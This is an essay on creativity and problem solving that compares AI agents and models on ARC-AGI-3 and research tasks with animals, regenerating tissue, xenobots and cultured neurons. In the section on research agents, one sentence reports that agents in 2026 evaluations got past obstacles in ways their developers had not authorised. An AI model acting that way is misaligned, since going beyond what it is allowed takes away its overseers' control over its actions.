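GPT-6 Astra followed in September. It scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, keeps some record of what has happened and passes on the model's moves.

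The 99.9% figure was soon compared with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison, which TNW had itself published, mixes results from two harnesses. On the same harness as the previous model, the new model scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Training on similar games could explain part of the rise. ARC Prize tries to discount scores from systems built for its games, but it can't inspect everything a developer used in training. The private games would be less unfamiliar to a model trained on thousands of generated games of the same sort, even if it had never seen the private ones. The model would still have to work out what each new game required, so its score would be evidence of learning within a familiar kind of problem.

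Scores on the public games are a poor guide to how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100% on them in July by Tycho, a system that can have a program written to model each game and tests that model against what happens. That is a sensible way to tackle an unfamiliar game, but ARC Prize has also released software that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so a perfect score need not involve any learning.

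### What Astra could remember

The harnesses differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the record when it becomes too long. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort.

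| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort made hardly any difference with the adapter, but without it Astra generally did better with more effort, perhaps because it had to use much of that effort to work out again what it had already understood. OpenAI had found this problem in GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to reinterpret the game at each move because the harness discarded its earlier reasoning.

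Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers see Astra's dependence on the adapter as a reason to doubt its top score. Whether the adapter should count against Astra depends on what this kind of harness adds. Some harnesses contain a lot of human insight into the games. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another, so its help was evidently specific to certain games. The Provider Adapter instead preserves what Astra has worked out for itself. The human testers also remembered their earlier thoughts, and would probably have scored much lower if they had forgotten everything but a few notes between moves.

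Memory alone is not enough. When OpenAI gave Sol the same kind of memory, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, but Astra scored more than twice that on harder games. The ability therefore seems to depend on both the model and its memory, with Astra much better than Sol at using stored information. The Standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model selects what to write down and allows fair comparisons between developers.

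At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $18 per game, even when they solved it.

In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where things were, what the controls did and which changes to make in what order. In a separate test that let it write and run code, it built a maze-solver for one game, extended it to deal with guards and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The notation and programs were useful and presumably new to Astra, since nobody had published the rules they described. They are fair evidence of psychological novelty, mostly of the exploratory kind.

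The player has to discover each game's goal, but a designer chose it, and the same move always has the same effect. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world and that it is not claiming Astra has human-level general intelligence.

### Improvised tools and simulated animals

Betty the crow had to find a new use for a piece of wire. *MacGyver* (2023), named after a television hero who escapes from trouble with household objects, tested language models on 1,683 similar written problems. For example, someone might have to recover a key from a drain with only a ruler, a candle and some string. A good answer requires divergent thinking to see that the candle could supply sticky wax, and practical judgement to turn that idea into a workable plan.

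The models of 2023 often proposed steps that were physically impossible or unnecessary, or used tools that the problem had not supplied, such as a magnet for the key. EscapeBench (2024), a later set of problems, put models in text versions of escape rooms, where they had to combine objects in unusual ways to discover what to do next. Without hints, they got about 15% of the way through on average. Both results are too old to show what current models can do.

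Unlike Betty's task, written problems also don't test whether a solution works. When she bent the wire badly, the bucket stayed in the tube. When a model describes sticking a key to a candle, nobody tests whether the wax holds. Somebody has to judge the plan from the description alone, and may overrate a persuasive plan or underrate an odd one that would have worked.

The Animal-AI environment avoids this by putting the machine in a simulated arena, where it has to move around to reach food. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) criticises earlier tests for using nearly the same tasks in training and testing, which produced programs that were superhuman at one problem but failed at a slightly different one. It instead borrows tasks from animal research and keeps the test tasks separate from training. In one such task, food might roll behind a wall. A machine that has only learned to approach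 visible food will stop pursuing it, while one that keeps track of hidden objects will go round the wall.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version with 900 such tasks. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), even the best entrants in the original competition, which were programs trained by reward, did significantly worse than a human child in seven of ten categories. The exceptions were finding food, internal modelling and numerosity. In 2024, researchers let language models control the simulated animal. The models could complete some of the tasks, but children still did better.

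Voudouris and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argue for more work like this because a test designed for people can overestimate or underestimate a machine's abilities. Naming unrelated words overestimates them, since random nouns score so well. ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness may underestimate them, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move can look unable to learn. The controls that crow and ape researchers use would help with both problems.

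### Research questions without published answers

Researchers have to decide what evidence would answer their question and when to abandon an approach, without the clear signal a player gets on finishing a game level. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such work, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the main question from a finished but unpublished paper and had researchers who had written that paper review the result. The agent could not have found the answer online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

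They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other required a way to detect when data in a table no longer resembled the data a model had learned from. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had web access, six days, $3,000 for use of the model and separate credits for running experiments.

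Both agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in the rented computers without help. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

The finished papers were poor. One reviewer gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 overall, and another gave the second paper 1 out of 6. Their originality scores were higher, at 3 and 2 out of 4. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small experiments that could not have shown whether the approaches worked. It had 110 hours left, but it wrote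 a paper arguing that no such method could work rather than starting again. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents had AI reviewers, which raised many of the complaints that the human experts later made. One of these reviewers saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They could generate and evaluate ideas, but they rarely tried something very different when an evaluation went badly.

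Kirgis and colleagues call this a lack of creative problem solving, though some of their co-authors prefer to call it poor reasoning or getting locked into an early view. People get locked in too, such as when they keep trying variations of the same wrong idea on a puzzle. The failure is therefore evidence about how well these agents create, but much weaker evidence that they create in a fundamentally unhuman way.

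There are other reasons for caution. Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. NeurIPS also rejects most human submissions. The agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing, and no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

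Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex to see whether the software around Opus 4.8 was to blame. Sol used up its money in just over two days and again made no new contribution, though it found a more realistic set of data. Since Sol had also done badly on ARC-AGI-3, this result doesn't show that the games and the research measure different abilities. A shadow evaluation of Astra would be more revealing because Astra can solve the games, but they finished before its release.

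They found no sign that the agents had faked results to make their papers more attractive. But in other evaluations in 2026, agents got past obstacles in ways their developers had not authorised.

### Looking for plans inside a network

In one game, Astra wrote down three changes to make to some coloured mechanisms, in order. The plan suggests foresight, though the model might have made the same moves without writing it. Researchers can only watch what a raven does with its stone and argue about what it had in mind, but they can record every number inside a neural network while it works, and change those numbers.

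*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, reports evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers separated the network's activity into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. Because the model writes one word at a time, they had expected it to improvise the second line and choose a rhyme only at the end.

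This alone would not show planning, because "grab it" might activate the "rabbit" feature without affecting what the model wrote next. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the end of the first line, and the model wrote a different second line that ended in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line about a garden that ended in "green", although this no longer rhymed.

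The most telling detail is that the model wrote several other words before "green", and they led up to it in a way that made sense. If the intervention had only made "green" more likely, the model might have written it straight away. The network was using a representation of a later word to choose earlier ones, which counts as foresight. A system trained to predict the next word can therefore look beyond it.

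However, this foresight covers only a very short distance, and the model is small and now old. The researchers studied the network through a simplified copy of its workings, which they said gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Games allow longer plans. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines this network with a search through possible moves, as AlphaGo does, but they tested the network alone. In positions where Leela found a single best line of play, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. They also replaced the activity at individual squares with activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this at a square that mattered only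 for a later move could have an unusually large effect on the network's immediate move. They selected positions that required looking ahead, so the results do not show that the network does this on every move.

Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can ruin the game. They trained simple detectors, called linear probes, to read the network's intentions for each square of the board. If h is the list of numbers describing the network's activity at that square, the probe gives each possible intention k a score:

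score for k = w_k · h + b_k

The probe learns the weights w_k and the constant b_k from many recorded games, and predicts the intention with the highest score. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off the square, if it ever did. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed a map of the route that the network seemed to be planning.

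The researchers then used the same weights to change the map. Adding a multiple of w_k to h makes the network's activity look more as it does when the network intends k:

new h = h + α × w_k

Here α sets the strength of the change. The researchers changed the network's activity along an alternative route, such as a longer way round to a box, and left the picture of the board unchanged. The player often took the new route. If the probes had been detecting a by-product that did not affect the player's moves, changing it should not have redirected the player. They also found that the network began to form these plans during training at about the same time as it began to benefit from extra computing time before moving.

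The Sokoban network learned from rewards, without being given a model of the game or a procedure for planning, and it still developed a representation of the future. Lind had argued that learning from rewards could explain the ravens' behaviour without any such representation. Lind may be right about ravens, but the Sokoban result means that showing an animal learned by association how to choose the right tool would not prove that it was acting without foresight.

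These experiments do not show that any network has the general faculty that Suddendorf and Corballis attribute to people. The Sokoban network plans only in Sokoban, and only about boxes currently on the board. A language model covers far more subjects, but the rhyme experiment tracked its planning over only one line. A better comparison with people would test whether changing one goal represented in an agent's network alters what the agent does over hours of work on a problem it has never seen. Researchers would first have to find that goal in the network, which is much harder than finding a planned rhyme word.

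## Frog and human cells that build new bodies

A salamander's whole response to losing a leg could have evolved, so a better test of creativity is how living tissue responds to a problem its ancestors are unlikely to have met. Biologists have created such problems by disrupting the growth of ordinary animals, and by removing cells from an animal and letting them form a different kind of body.

### Tadpoles with misplaced faces

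When a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws have to move. If each organ travelled a fixed distance in a fixed direction, an eye that started a millimetre too far back would end up too far back by the same amount. Laura Vandenberg and colleagues studied tadpoles whose facial organs were in the wrong places. According to Levin, the organs took unusual paths and travelled different distances, as needed, and the animals still developed largely normal frog faces.

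Simple feedback could produce this result. Suppose that an organ repeatedly corrects a fraction k of its remaining error e:

next e = (1 − k) × e

If k is 0.2, about 11% of the error remains after ten corrections, wherever the organ started. Something in the tissue has to detect the error, so the tissue must carry some information about where the organ belongs, but this rule doesn't require a picture of a frog's face.

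Tadpoles cannot correct every defect. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) exposed frog embryos to one of two drugs that deform the face. They then removed the drug and measured the tadpoles' faces at two later stages before metamorphosis. Tadpoles exposed to thioridazine had misshapen eyes and mouths at the first stage but largely normal ones by the second, although some jaw cartilage was still slightly out of place. In tadpoles exposed to ivermectin, the defects persisted or got worse.

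One cartilage was about equally misshapen at first in tadpoles given thioridazine and those given ivermectin, but it recovered only after thioridazine, so the size of the defect doesn't explain the difference in recovery. Genes involved in remodelling tissue became more active only in the recovering tadpoles. The ivermectin result suggests that correction depends on particular mechanisms, which some drugs may disrupt. Researchers had assumed that tadpoles could start to correct any facial defect unless a structure was missing.

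### Flatworms that regrow their heads in barium

Barium chloride blocks the channels that carry potassium across cell membranes. A flatworm placed in it soon loses its head, then grows a new one that tolerates barium. According to *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, flatworms are unlikely to have a built-in response to barium because their ancestors would not have met it often. Yet only a handful of genes changed activity in the new heads, and it is unclear how the cells found the right ones among tens of thousands.

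The cells may have a stored response to a more common stress that also works against barium. They may instead rely on inherited feedback, such as making more ion pumps whenever their salt balance is disturbed. Or they might search for a solution. *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells* (Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that cells under an unfamiliar stress can change their gene activity at random until something relieves the stress, and that different cells find different solutions. Such a search would be the closest of the three to invention, because the solution would come from trial and error within one lifetime.

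If each worm searched for a solution on its own, different worms might find different ones. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, looked for such differences by measuring gene activity in individual worms. The earlier study had pooled its worms and not separated the effects of barium from those of regrowing a head. The new study compared 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium with six that had regrown from tail pieces in ordinary water and six intact worms.

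The barium worms differed from the intact worms in the activity of 132 of about 39,700 genes, and the worms regrown from tails differed in 1,853. Only 42 genes were on both lists, so the barium response isn't just ordinary regeneration. Ten of the 12 barium worms had similar patterns of gene activity, and the other two may have formed a second group. Kapsetaki and colleagues conclude that the data do not fit the idea that each worm could find its own solution from among many. Worms kept alone also responded much like worms kept in groups of 30, which the researchers think may mean the response is "intrinsically encoded".

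These results weaken the case for individual invention but don't rule out that the worms searched for a solution. The worms came from clonal colonies, so they might have found the same solution because they were so alike. The researchers also measured only survivors that had finished regrowing. Since measuring a worm's gene activity kills it, they could not see whether any worm had tried another solution first. Sampling different worms every day during regrowth would show whether gene activity passes through other patterns before it settles.

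### What Levin means by problem solving

Levin describes cells as navigating a space of possible animal shapes, which he calls morphospace. A biologist who claims that tissue solves problems should specify the problem space, the goal state and a competency that an experiment can test. For the tadpole, the problem space is all possible arrangements of its facial organs, and the goal state is a normal frog's face. The competency is the ability to form that face from different starting arrangements and despite obstacles.

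Without these details, someone could watch any process and then claim that its outcome had been the goal. Obstacles matter because even a stone rolling downhill can reach the same valley from many starting points. If the stone falls into a hollow on the way, it stays there, whereas a more capable system could get out by temporarily moving away from its goal. Levin uses such hollows, or local minima, to distinguish better navigators from worse ones.

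His example of newts with artificially enlarged cells shows more flexibility than simple feedback. A newt's kidney tubule normally has several cells around its circumference. When the cells are larger, fewer of them form a tubule of the usual size. When they are huge, a single cell bends around itself to form the tube, using a different molecular mechanism. This fits James's definition of intelligence well, because the cells reach the same goal by different means.

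It is less clear whether any of this is creative. A normal frog face or newt kidney is effective but not original, so any originality must lie in how the tissue reached that form. Biobots (xenobots and similar bodies made from other cells) are a better test because the body itself is new.

### How researchers make xenobots

The first xenobots, which Sam Kriegman and colleagues described in 2020, began as computer designs. An evolutionary algorithm searched for arrangements of simulated skin and heart tissue that would move as far as possible. The researchers then cut and shaped real frog tissue to match some of the best designs. Heart cells contract without a signal from a brain, and the arrangement of the tissue turned their contractions into movement across a dish.

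A later kind needs no sculpting. The University of Vermont's *Scientists create next generation living robots* explains that these xenobots move with cilia, tiny beating hairs that normally push mucus along. Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, describe how they form:

1. Researchers cut a piece of tissue that would have become skin from the top of an early frog embryo.
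2. The piece curls into a bowl and closes into a ball within about half an hour.
3. By the third day, some of the surface cells have grown cilia and the ball begins to move.
4. It lives for nine or ten days without food, using yolk already in its cells.

Xenobots can pass through tubes and mazes and circle a speck of material, as Abramson and Levin (2021) report in *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*. An object that keeps moving and slides along the walls may eventually come out of a maze, so getting through one doesn't show that a xenobot has solved it. Getting faster with practice, or finding another route when an experimenter blocked the usual one, would be better evidence.

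Xenobots also repair themselves. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes an experiment in which Douglas Blackiston and colleagues cut xenobots about halfway through. The wounds closed within 15 minutes, the xenobots became round again and none died. Self-repair is useful in a robot, but the cells may not have had to invent anything, because the tissue had already closed into a ball once, after the researchers cut it from the embryo.

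### Xenobots that gathered loose cells

In 2021, Kriegman and colleagues put xenobots in a dish with thousands of loose frog stem cells. As they swam, the xenobots pushed some of the cells into piles. The cells in each pile stuck together, and large enough piles developed into new swimming xenobots, which could gather cells in turn. The researchers called this kinematic self-replication, because the xenobots produced new bodies by moving materials together instead of growing and dividing.

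With spherical parents, the process usually died out after one or two generations. The team ran an evolutionary search for a better parent shape and found a C shape, like Pac-Man. With C-shaped parents, the process could continue for up to four generations. The offspring were still spheres, so they did not inherit the computer's design. The design helped because the first parents' open mouths collected more cells, which gave later generations a better start.

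"Generation" is a loose word here, because the offspring grew from cells the researchers supplied, not from the parent's own. Tufts University's *Scientists Create Novel Organism With Primitive Nervous System* even calls the new bodies "siblings". The process doesn't require a goal of reproducing, because a moving object pushes things in its path and embryonic frog cells tend to stick together.

A simple control would be to drive a C-shaped piece of plastic along the paths that real xenobots had taken. If it made equally good piles, the xenobots' ability to respond to their surroundings would have added nothing. A researcher could also scatter a half-finished pile. If the xenobots then changed how they moved and rebuilt the pile more often than chance collisions would, that would be evidence of a goal.

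### Anthrobots from adult human cells

Frog embryos are unusually good at reorganising themselves, so xenobots might have depended on that ability. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* describes anthrobots, which are bodies made from the airway cells of adult donors. The cells had spent four to eight decades in the flat lining of the windpipe, and the researchers did not alter their genome or give them a scaffold. In culture, single cells multiplied into small balls, which could swim after the researchers changed the conditions to make the cilia face outwards.

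The team also grew a layer of human neurons, scratched a gap in it and placed a cluster of anthrobots across the gap. Neurons grew underneath the cluster and joined the two sides. Nobody had designed the anthrobots to do this, and airway cells have no obvious reason to help neurons grow. But the researchers placed the cluster there themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that anthrobots look for damage or try to repair it. The anthrobots may have released something that helps neurons grow, or given the neurons a surface to grow along. Testing dead anthrobots, and fluid in which living ones had swum, would help to distinguish these explanations.

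In *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025) report that anthrobots can heal their own injuries too. They also found that the cells' epigenetic age, an estimate based on chemical marks on DNA, fell when the cells formed anthrobots. Forming a new body can therefore change the state of adult cells considerably, but this doesn't show that the cells solved a problem.

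### Gene activity and vibration in xenobots

Pai and colleagues asked whether cells use the same genes differently in a xenobot. They compared unsculpted xenobots with frog embryos of the same age and found 1,962 gene transcripts that were much more abundant in the xenobots. Some of this difference was inevitable, since a xenobot is all skin and an embryo is only about 10% skin. So they removed every gene known to be active in the relevant skin cells, along with those they could not identify or match to a human gene, which left 537. They also raised embryos in the xenobots' saltier water, which changed the activity of only six genes, so salt was not the main cause of the difference.

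Many of the 537 genes are involved in movement, stress or building tissue, and some are linked to sensing sound and touch. Pai and colleagues also found that gene activity varied more between xenobots than between embryos. They suggest that the xenobots might be exploring different patterns of gene activity to cope with their new form, as stressed cells do.

The evidence for greater variation is less secure than it looks. Each measurement came from a pool of 50 xenobots or ten embryos, so Pai and colleagues had to estimate how much individuals varied from the differences between pools. In their later work at the same laboratory, Fotowat and colleagues give a formula for doing this:

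individual variation = variation between pools × √(number in each pool)

If Pai and colleagues used the same formula, it multiplied the xenobots' figures by about 7.1 and the embryos' by about 3.2. That alone would make the xenobots look 2.2 times as variable as the embryos, close to the average difference of 2.1 times that they reported. The formula is correct if the pools differ only because they contain different individuals. If handling or sequencing also makes them differ, the formula exaggerates the variation, more so for larger pools. Measuring xenobots one at a time, as Kapsetaki and colleagues did with worms, would avoid the problem.

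The genes linked to sound led Pai and colleagues to test whether xenobots respond to vibration. They filmed seven xenobots for ten minutes before, during and after a vibration of 300 hertz. The xenobots normally turned in circles, but during the vibration they moved in straighter paths and reached higher speeds. Afterwards they went back to circling. Younger xenobots without cilia did not move, so the vibration wasn't simply pushing xenobots through the water.

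Embryos of the same age did not respond, but this comparison is weaker because the researchers had anaesthetised only the embryos. They used the anaesthetic to stop the embryos' muscles moving, but it also blocks responses to sensation. The experiment shows that xenobots respond to vibration, but not that embryos can't. The xenobots' response stopped when the vibration did, so it is not evidence of memory.

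### Biobots with neurons

Fotowat and colleagues gave xenobots cells that could form a nervous system, and called the result neurobots. They separated cells from about 50 embryos and kept them apart for three hours, which makes such cells turn into neurons. They then placed clumps of these cells inside a fresh piece of skin tissue before it closed. The neurons grew throughout the body and formed what looked like connections with one another. Imaging showed that the neurons were active. No two neurobots had the same wiring.

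To find out whether the neurons affected behaviour, they filmed 46 neurobots and 48 ordinary biobots for half an hour each. They measured complexity by counting the regular rhythms in each path. A biobot that swims in a steady circle has one rhythm. One that makes small, quick loops while following a large, slow circle has two, and its position from left to right over time is roughly:

x(t) = A cos(2πf₁t) + B cos(2πf₂t)

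Here A and B are the sizes of the two circles, and f₁ and f₂ are how often the biobot completes each one. The neurobots followed more complex paths on average and spent less time idle.

The neurons may not have caused the neurobots' more complex paths. Biobots implanted with cells that had not turned into neurons also followed somewhat more complex paths than ordinary ones, although that difference was not statistically significant. Neurobots with more nerve fibres did not follow more complex paths. They did have a lower density of ciliated cells, so the neurons might have affected movement by changing the body instead of by sending signals.

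A drug that causes seizures in animals gave slightly better evidence that the neurons control movement. It made the paths of 14 of 16 ordinary biobots less complex and those of most of the 16 neurobots more complex. But ordinary biobots have no neurons, so the drug evidently affects other cells too. Fotowat and colleagues say that switching particular neurons on and off would be a better test. Even if the neurons do control movement, a more complex path need not be more useful. A neurobot that circled steadily towards something it needed would score lower for complexity than one that wandered in elaborate loops.

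The neurobots also had unusually active genes for vision, including genes normally active only in a frog's eyes. Fotowat and colleagues thought neurobots might respond to light but had not yet tested this. The test would be easy, and a response would show that these genes do something in the new body.

### Whether a new body escapes its evolutionary history

Levin and his colleagues argue that biobots are valuable because they did not evolve to live in their present form. Frogs evolved to survive as embryos, tadpoles and adults, but no population of swimming balls of skin has ever competed to survive. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* points out that the same frog genome can produce either a tadpole or a xenobot. Selection for success as a xenobot therefore cannot explain a xenobot's appearance or behavior.

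A sceptic can accept this and still say that selection explains nearly everything a xenobot does. Its cells have evolved to stick together, close wounds and grow cilia. Cilia already move frog embryos, so one could expect a free-floating ball of ciliated skin to swim. Pai and colleagues' results partly fit this account. The genes that became more active in xenobots tended to be evolutionarily ancient, so the cells seem to be using old genes in a new setting.

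The dispute resembles the one over whether Betty the crow was following an old routine when she bent her wire. Using an old ability on something unfamiliar can still be combinational creativity. It is more impressive when the old response fails and the animal or tissue does something else, as newt cells do when they are too large to form a tube in the usual way.

Inherited responses can also be flexible. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes experiments by the American biologist Herbert Spencer Jennings on *Stentor roeselii*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled organism. When he squirted an irritating dye at it from a pipette, it first bent away. If that failed, it used its cilia to push water at the pipette, and if that failed too, it contracted into its base. The organisms typically went through the same sequence, so both the responses and their order had probably evolved, although someone seeing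 one for the first time might think it was inventing ways to escape.

Self-organisation is another possible explanation besides problem solving. Oil droplets in water merge into larger drops without any goal, and a clump of sticky cells may become round for similar reasons. That could explain a xenobot's shape, but it explains the barium worms less well, because they regrow a complicated structure and change the activity of particular genes to suit a particular poison. Levin's critics and supporters would therefore do better to argue about one ability at a time, since a biobot could close a wound by a fixed response and still solve some other problem.

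### What people, algorithms and cells contributed

*Biological Robots* explains that xenobots' makers also call them reconfigurable organisms, because researchers can detach and rearrange their cells like the modules of a robot. It adds that designing them is so unintuitive that people have to narrow down the options first. The division of work varies greatly between biobots.

| Biobot | What people did | What the algorithm did | What the cells did |
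|---|---|---|---|
| Sculpted xenobot, 2020 | Set the task and shaped the tissue | Found the arrangement of skin and heart tissue | Held together and contracted |
| Unsculpted xenobot | Cut tissue from an embryo | Nothing | Formed a ball, grew cilia and swam |
| C-shaped parent, 2021 | Set the task, shaped the parents and supplied loose cells | Found the C shape | Swam, stuck together and developed into new xenobots |
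| Anthrobot | Collected airway cells and set the culture conditions | Nothing | Multiplied, formed a ball, grew cilia and swam |
| Neurobot | Prepared neural cells and implanted them | Nothing | Grew neurons and connected them |

The algorithm deserves much of the credit for the shape of the sculpted xenobots, because the cells made the design work but did not choose it. The design was original and effective at moving, the task the researchers had set. This is the same kind of exploratory creativity as when the six-legged robot learned to walk on its elbows.

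No person or program designed the bodies of unsculpted xenobots and anthrobots. The cells produced something new, but it is harder to say what the new bodies were effective for. Swimming is useful to an animal that needs to find food or escape, but a xenobot cannot eat and will die in about ten days wherever it goes. Healing is a better example of effectiveness, since closing a wound presumably helps a xenobot survive, but healing is also the ability its cells are most likely to have inherited.

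*AggreBots* describes a way to build biobots by guiding modules of ciliated tissue to join together, so that researchers can influence how the biobots move by arranging the parts. This makes biobots more useful as machines, and it gives the researchers more of the credit, just as a detailed prompt gives a writer more of the credit for a language model's poem.

### Memory, learning and loose words

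Descriptions of biobots often make them sound more like animals than the experiments justify. *Mind the matter* describes xenobots as foraging, though they have no way of eating. *Wetware network-based AI* (2026) lists "environmental memory" among their behaviours and connects them with agency and goal-orientation. Such words can be useful if they suggest an experiment, but they can also make a simple response sound like a mental achievement.

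The word "memory" is especially hard to apply to cells because almost anything that happens to a cell can leave a trace. *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells* describes insulin-producing cells that receive two pulses of glucose 20 minutes apart and release twice as much insulin during the second as during the first. It then asks whether such traces hold enough information to count as memories. One way to decide is by what a trace lets the cells do. A dent in a car door, for example, is a lasting record of a collision, but it doesn't help the car avoid another.

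At least some animals can keep memories outside the brain. Scientific American describes flatworms that learned to find liver in a rough-floored dish and were then decapitated. After growing new heads, they learned to go for the food more quickly than worms that had lived in a smooth dish, so some trace of the training must have survived outside the original brain. But this doesn't show that a ball of skin can learn, because flatworms have a long evolutionary history as flatworms, and these worms had new brains by the time of the test.

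In 2021, Abramson and Levin wrote that xenobots' capacity to learn was "as yet unknown". They argued that nobody can settle whether a creature can learn by looking at its anatomy or ancestry, and that biologists should use the behavioural tests psychologists developed for animals. They recommended starting with simple forms of learning, such as habituation, in which a response weakens when a harmless stimulus keeps recurring, and sensitisation, in which repetition strengthens the response. Associative learning is more demanding because the subject has to connect one thing with another.

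Researchers have since reported something closer to memory in xenobots. *Behavioral, Physiological, and Transcriptional Mechanisms of Memory in a Synthetic Living Construct* (Cowing, 2026) summarises a preprint in which xenobots were exposed to either an extract of frog embryos or ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy and signalling. Both substances changed how the xenobots moved and how water flowed around them, but not how their cilia beat. The preprint reports that each substance had different lasting effects, and it describes these effects as memories.

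If other laboratories confirm this, xenobots retain some information about what has happened to them. This goes further than the vibration experiment but does not show associative learning, because each chemical could cause its own lasting change in the cells without the xenobot connecting it to anything else. Fotowat and colleagues report no test of learning in neurobots, although having a nervous system makes neurobots obvious candidates.

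Researchers could test xenobots for associative learning by adapting the behavioural methods that Abramson and Levin recommend. They could expose each xenobot to two vibration frequencies, always following one with ATP and never the other, and swap the frequencies for half the group. They would then play each frequency without ATP. If the xenobots responded to the frequency that had preceded ATP as though ATP were coming, they would have learned an association, and neither the vibration nor the chemical alone could explain the response. Their cells could have inherited an ability to learn, but not the connection between ATP and a frequency that the researchers had picked at random.

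## Cultured neurons that learn and minimal cells that evolve

Researchers have gone further with neurons in a dish than with neurobots by testing whether the neurons learn. The neurons controlled a paddle in a computer game and had no other body. Another team let a bacterium evolve for 300 days after engineers had removed nearly half its genes. Both systems started badly and improved at something their ancestors had never faced, so a ready-made response is a less likely explanation than it was for a xenobot healing a cut.

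### How a dish of neurons played Pong

In the arcade game Pong, the player slides a paddle up and down to hit a moving ball. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected a simple version of the game to neurons growing in a single layer on a chip. Some of the neurons came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. The system, called DishBrain, recorded from about 1,000 electrodes and stimulated the cells through eight. It worked like this:

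1. The eight electrodes signalled where the ball was. The choice of electrode showed the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the pulses came faster as the ball approached.
2. Every 10 milliseconds, software counted the electrical spikes in two "motor" regions. More activity in one region moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes gave the same regular burst for a tenth of a second and the game continued.
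4. If the paddle missed, the electrodes fired at random times and places for four seconds, at twice the voltage. After a pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

The pulse rate rose in a straight line. If d is how far the ball has travelled towards the paddle's side, from 0 to 1, the rate is:

pulses per second = 4 + 36 × d

The feedback was based on the free energy principle, the theory that living systems act to make what they sense more predictable. If the theory is right, a culture should learn to hit the ball, because a hit brings an orderly signal and a miss brings noise. The software adjusted for differences in activity between the motor regions, which would otherwise have driven the paddle to one side. The software did not learn from the game, so any learning had to happen in the cells.

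### How much the cultures improved

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the next fifteen, mainly by the average number of hits before a miss. The controls were chips that held liquid but no cells, living cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals about the ball, and a paddle moved by random numbers. Across 399 sessions, only the cultures that received the signals improved. The human cells began worse than the chips without cells and ended better than every control.

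The change had a t-value of 10.44 over 138 sessions with human cells and 6.15 over 101 sessions with mouse cells. For a before-and-after comparison, t can be turned into an effect size:

effect size = t / √(number of sessions)

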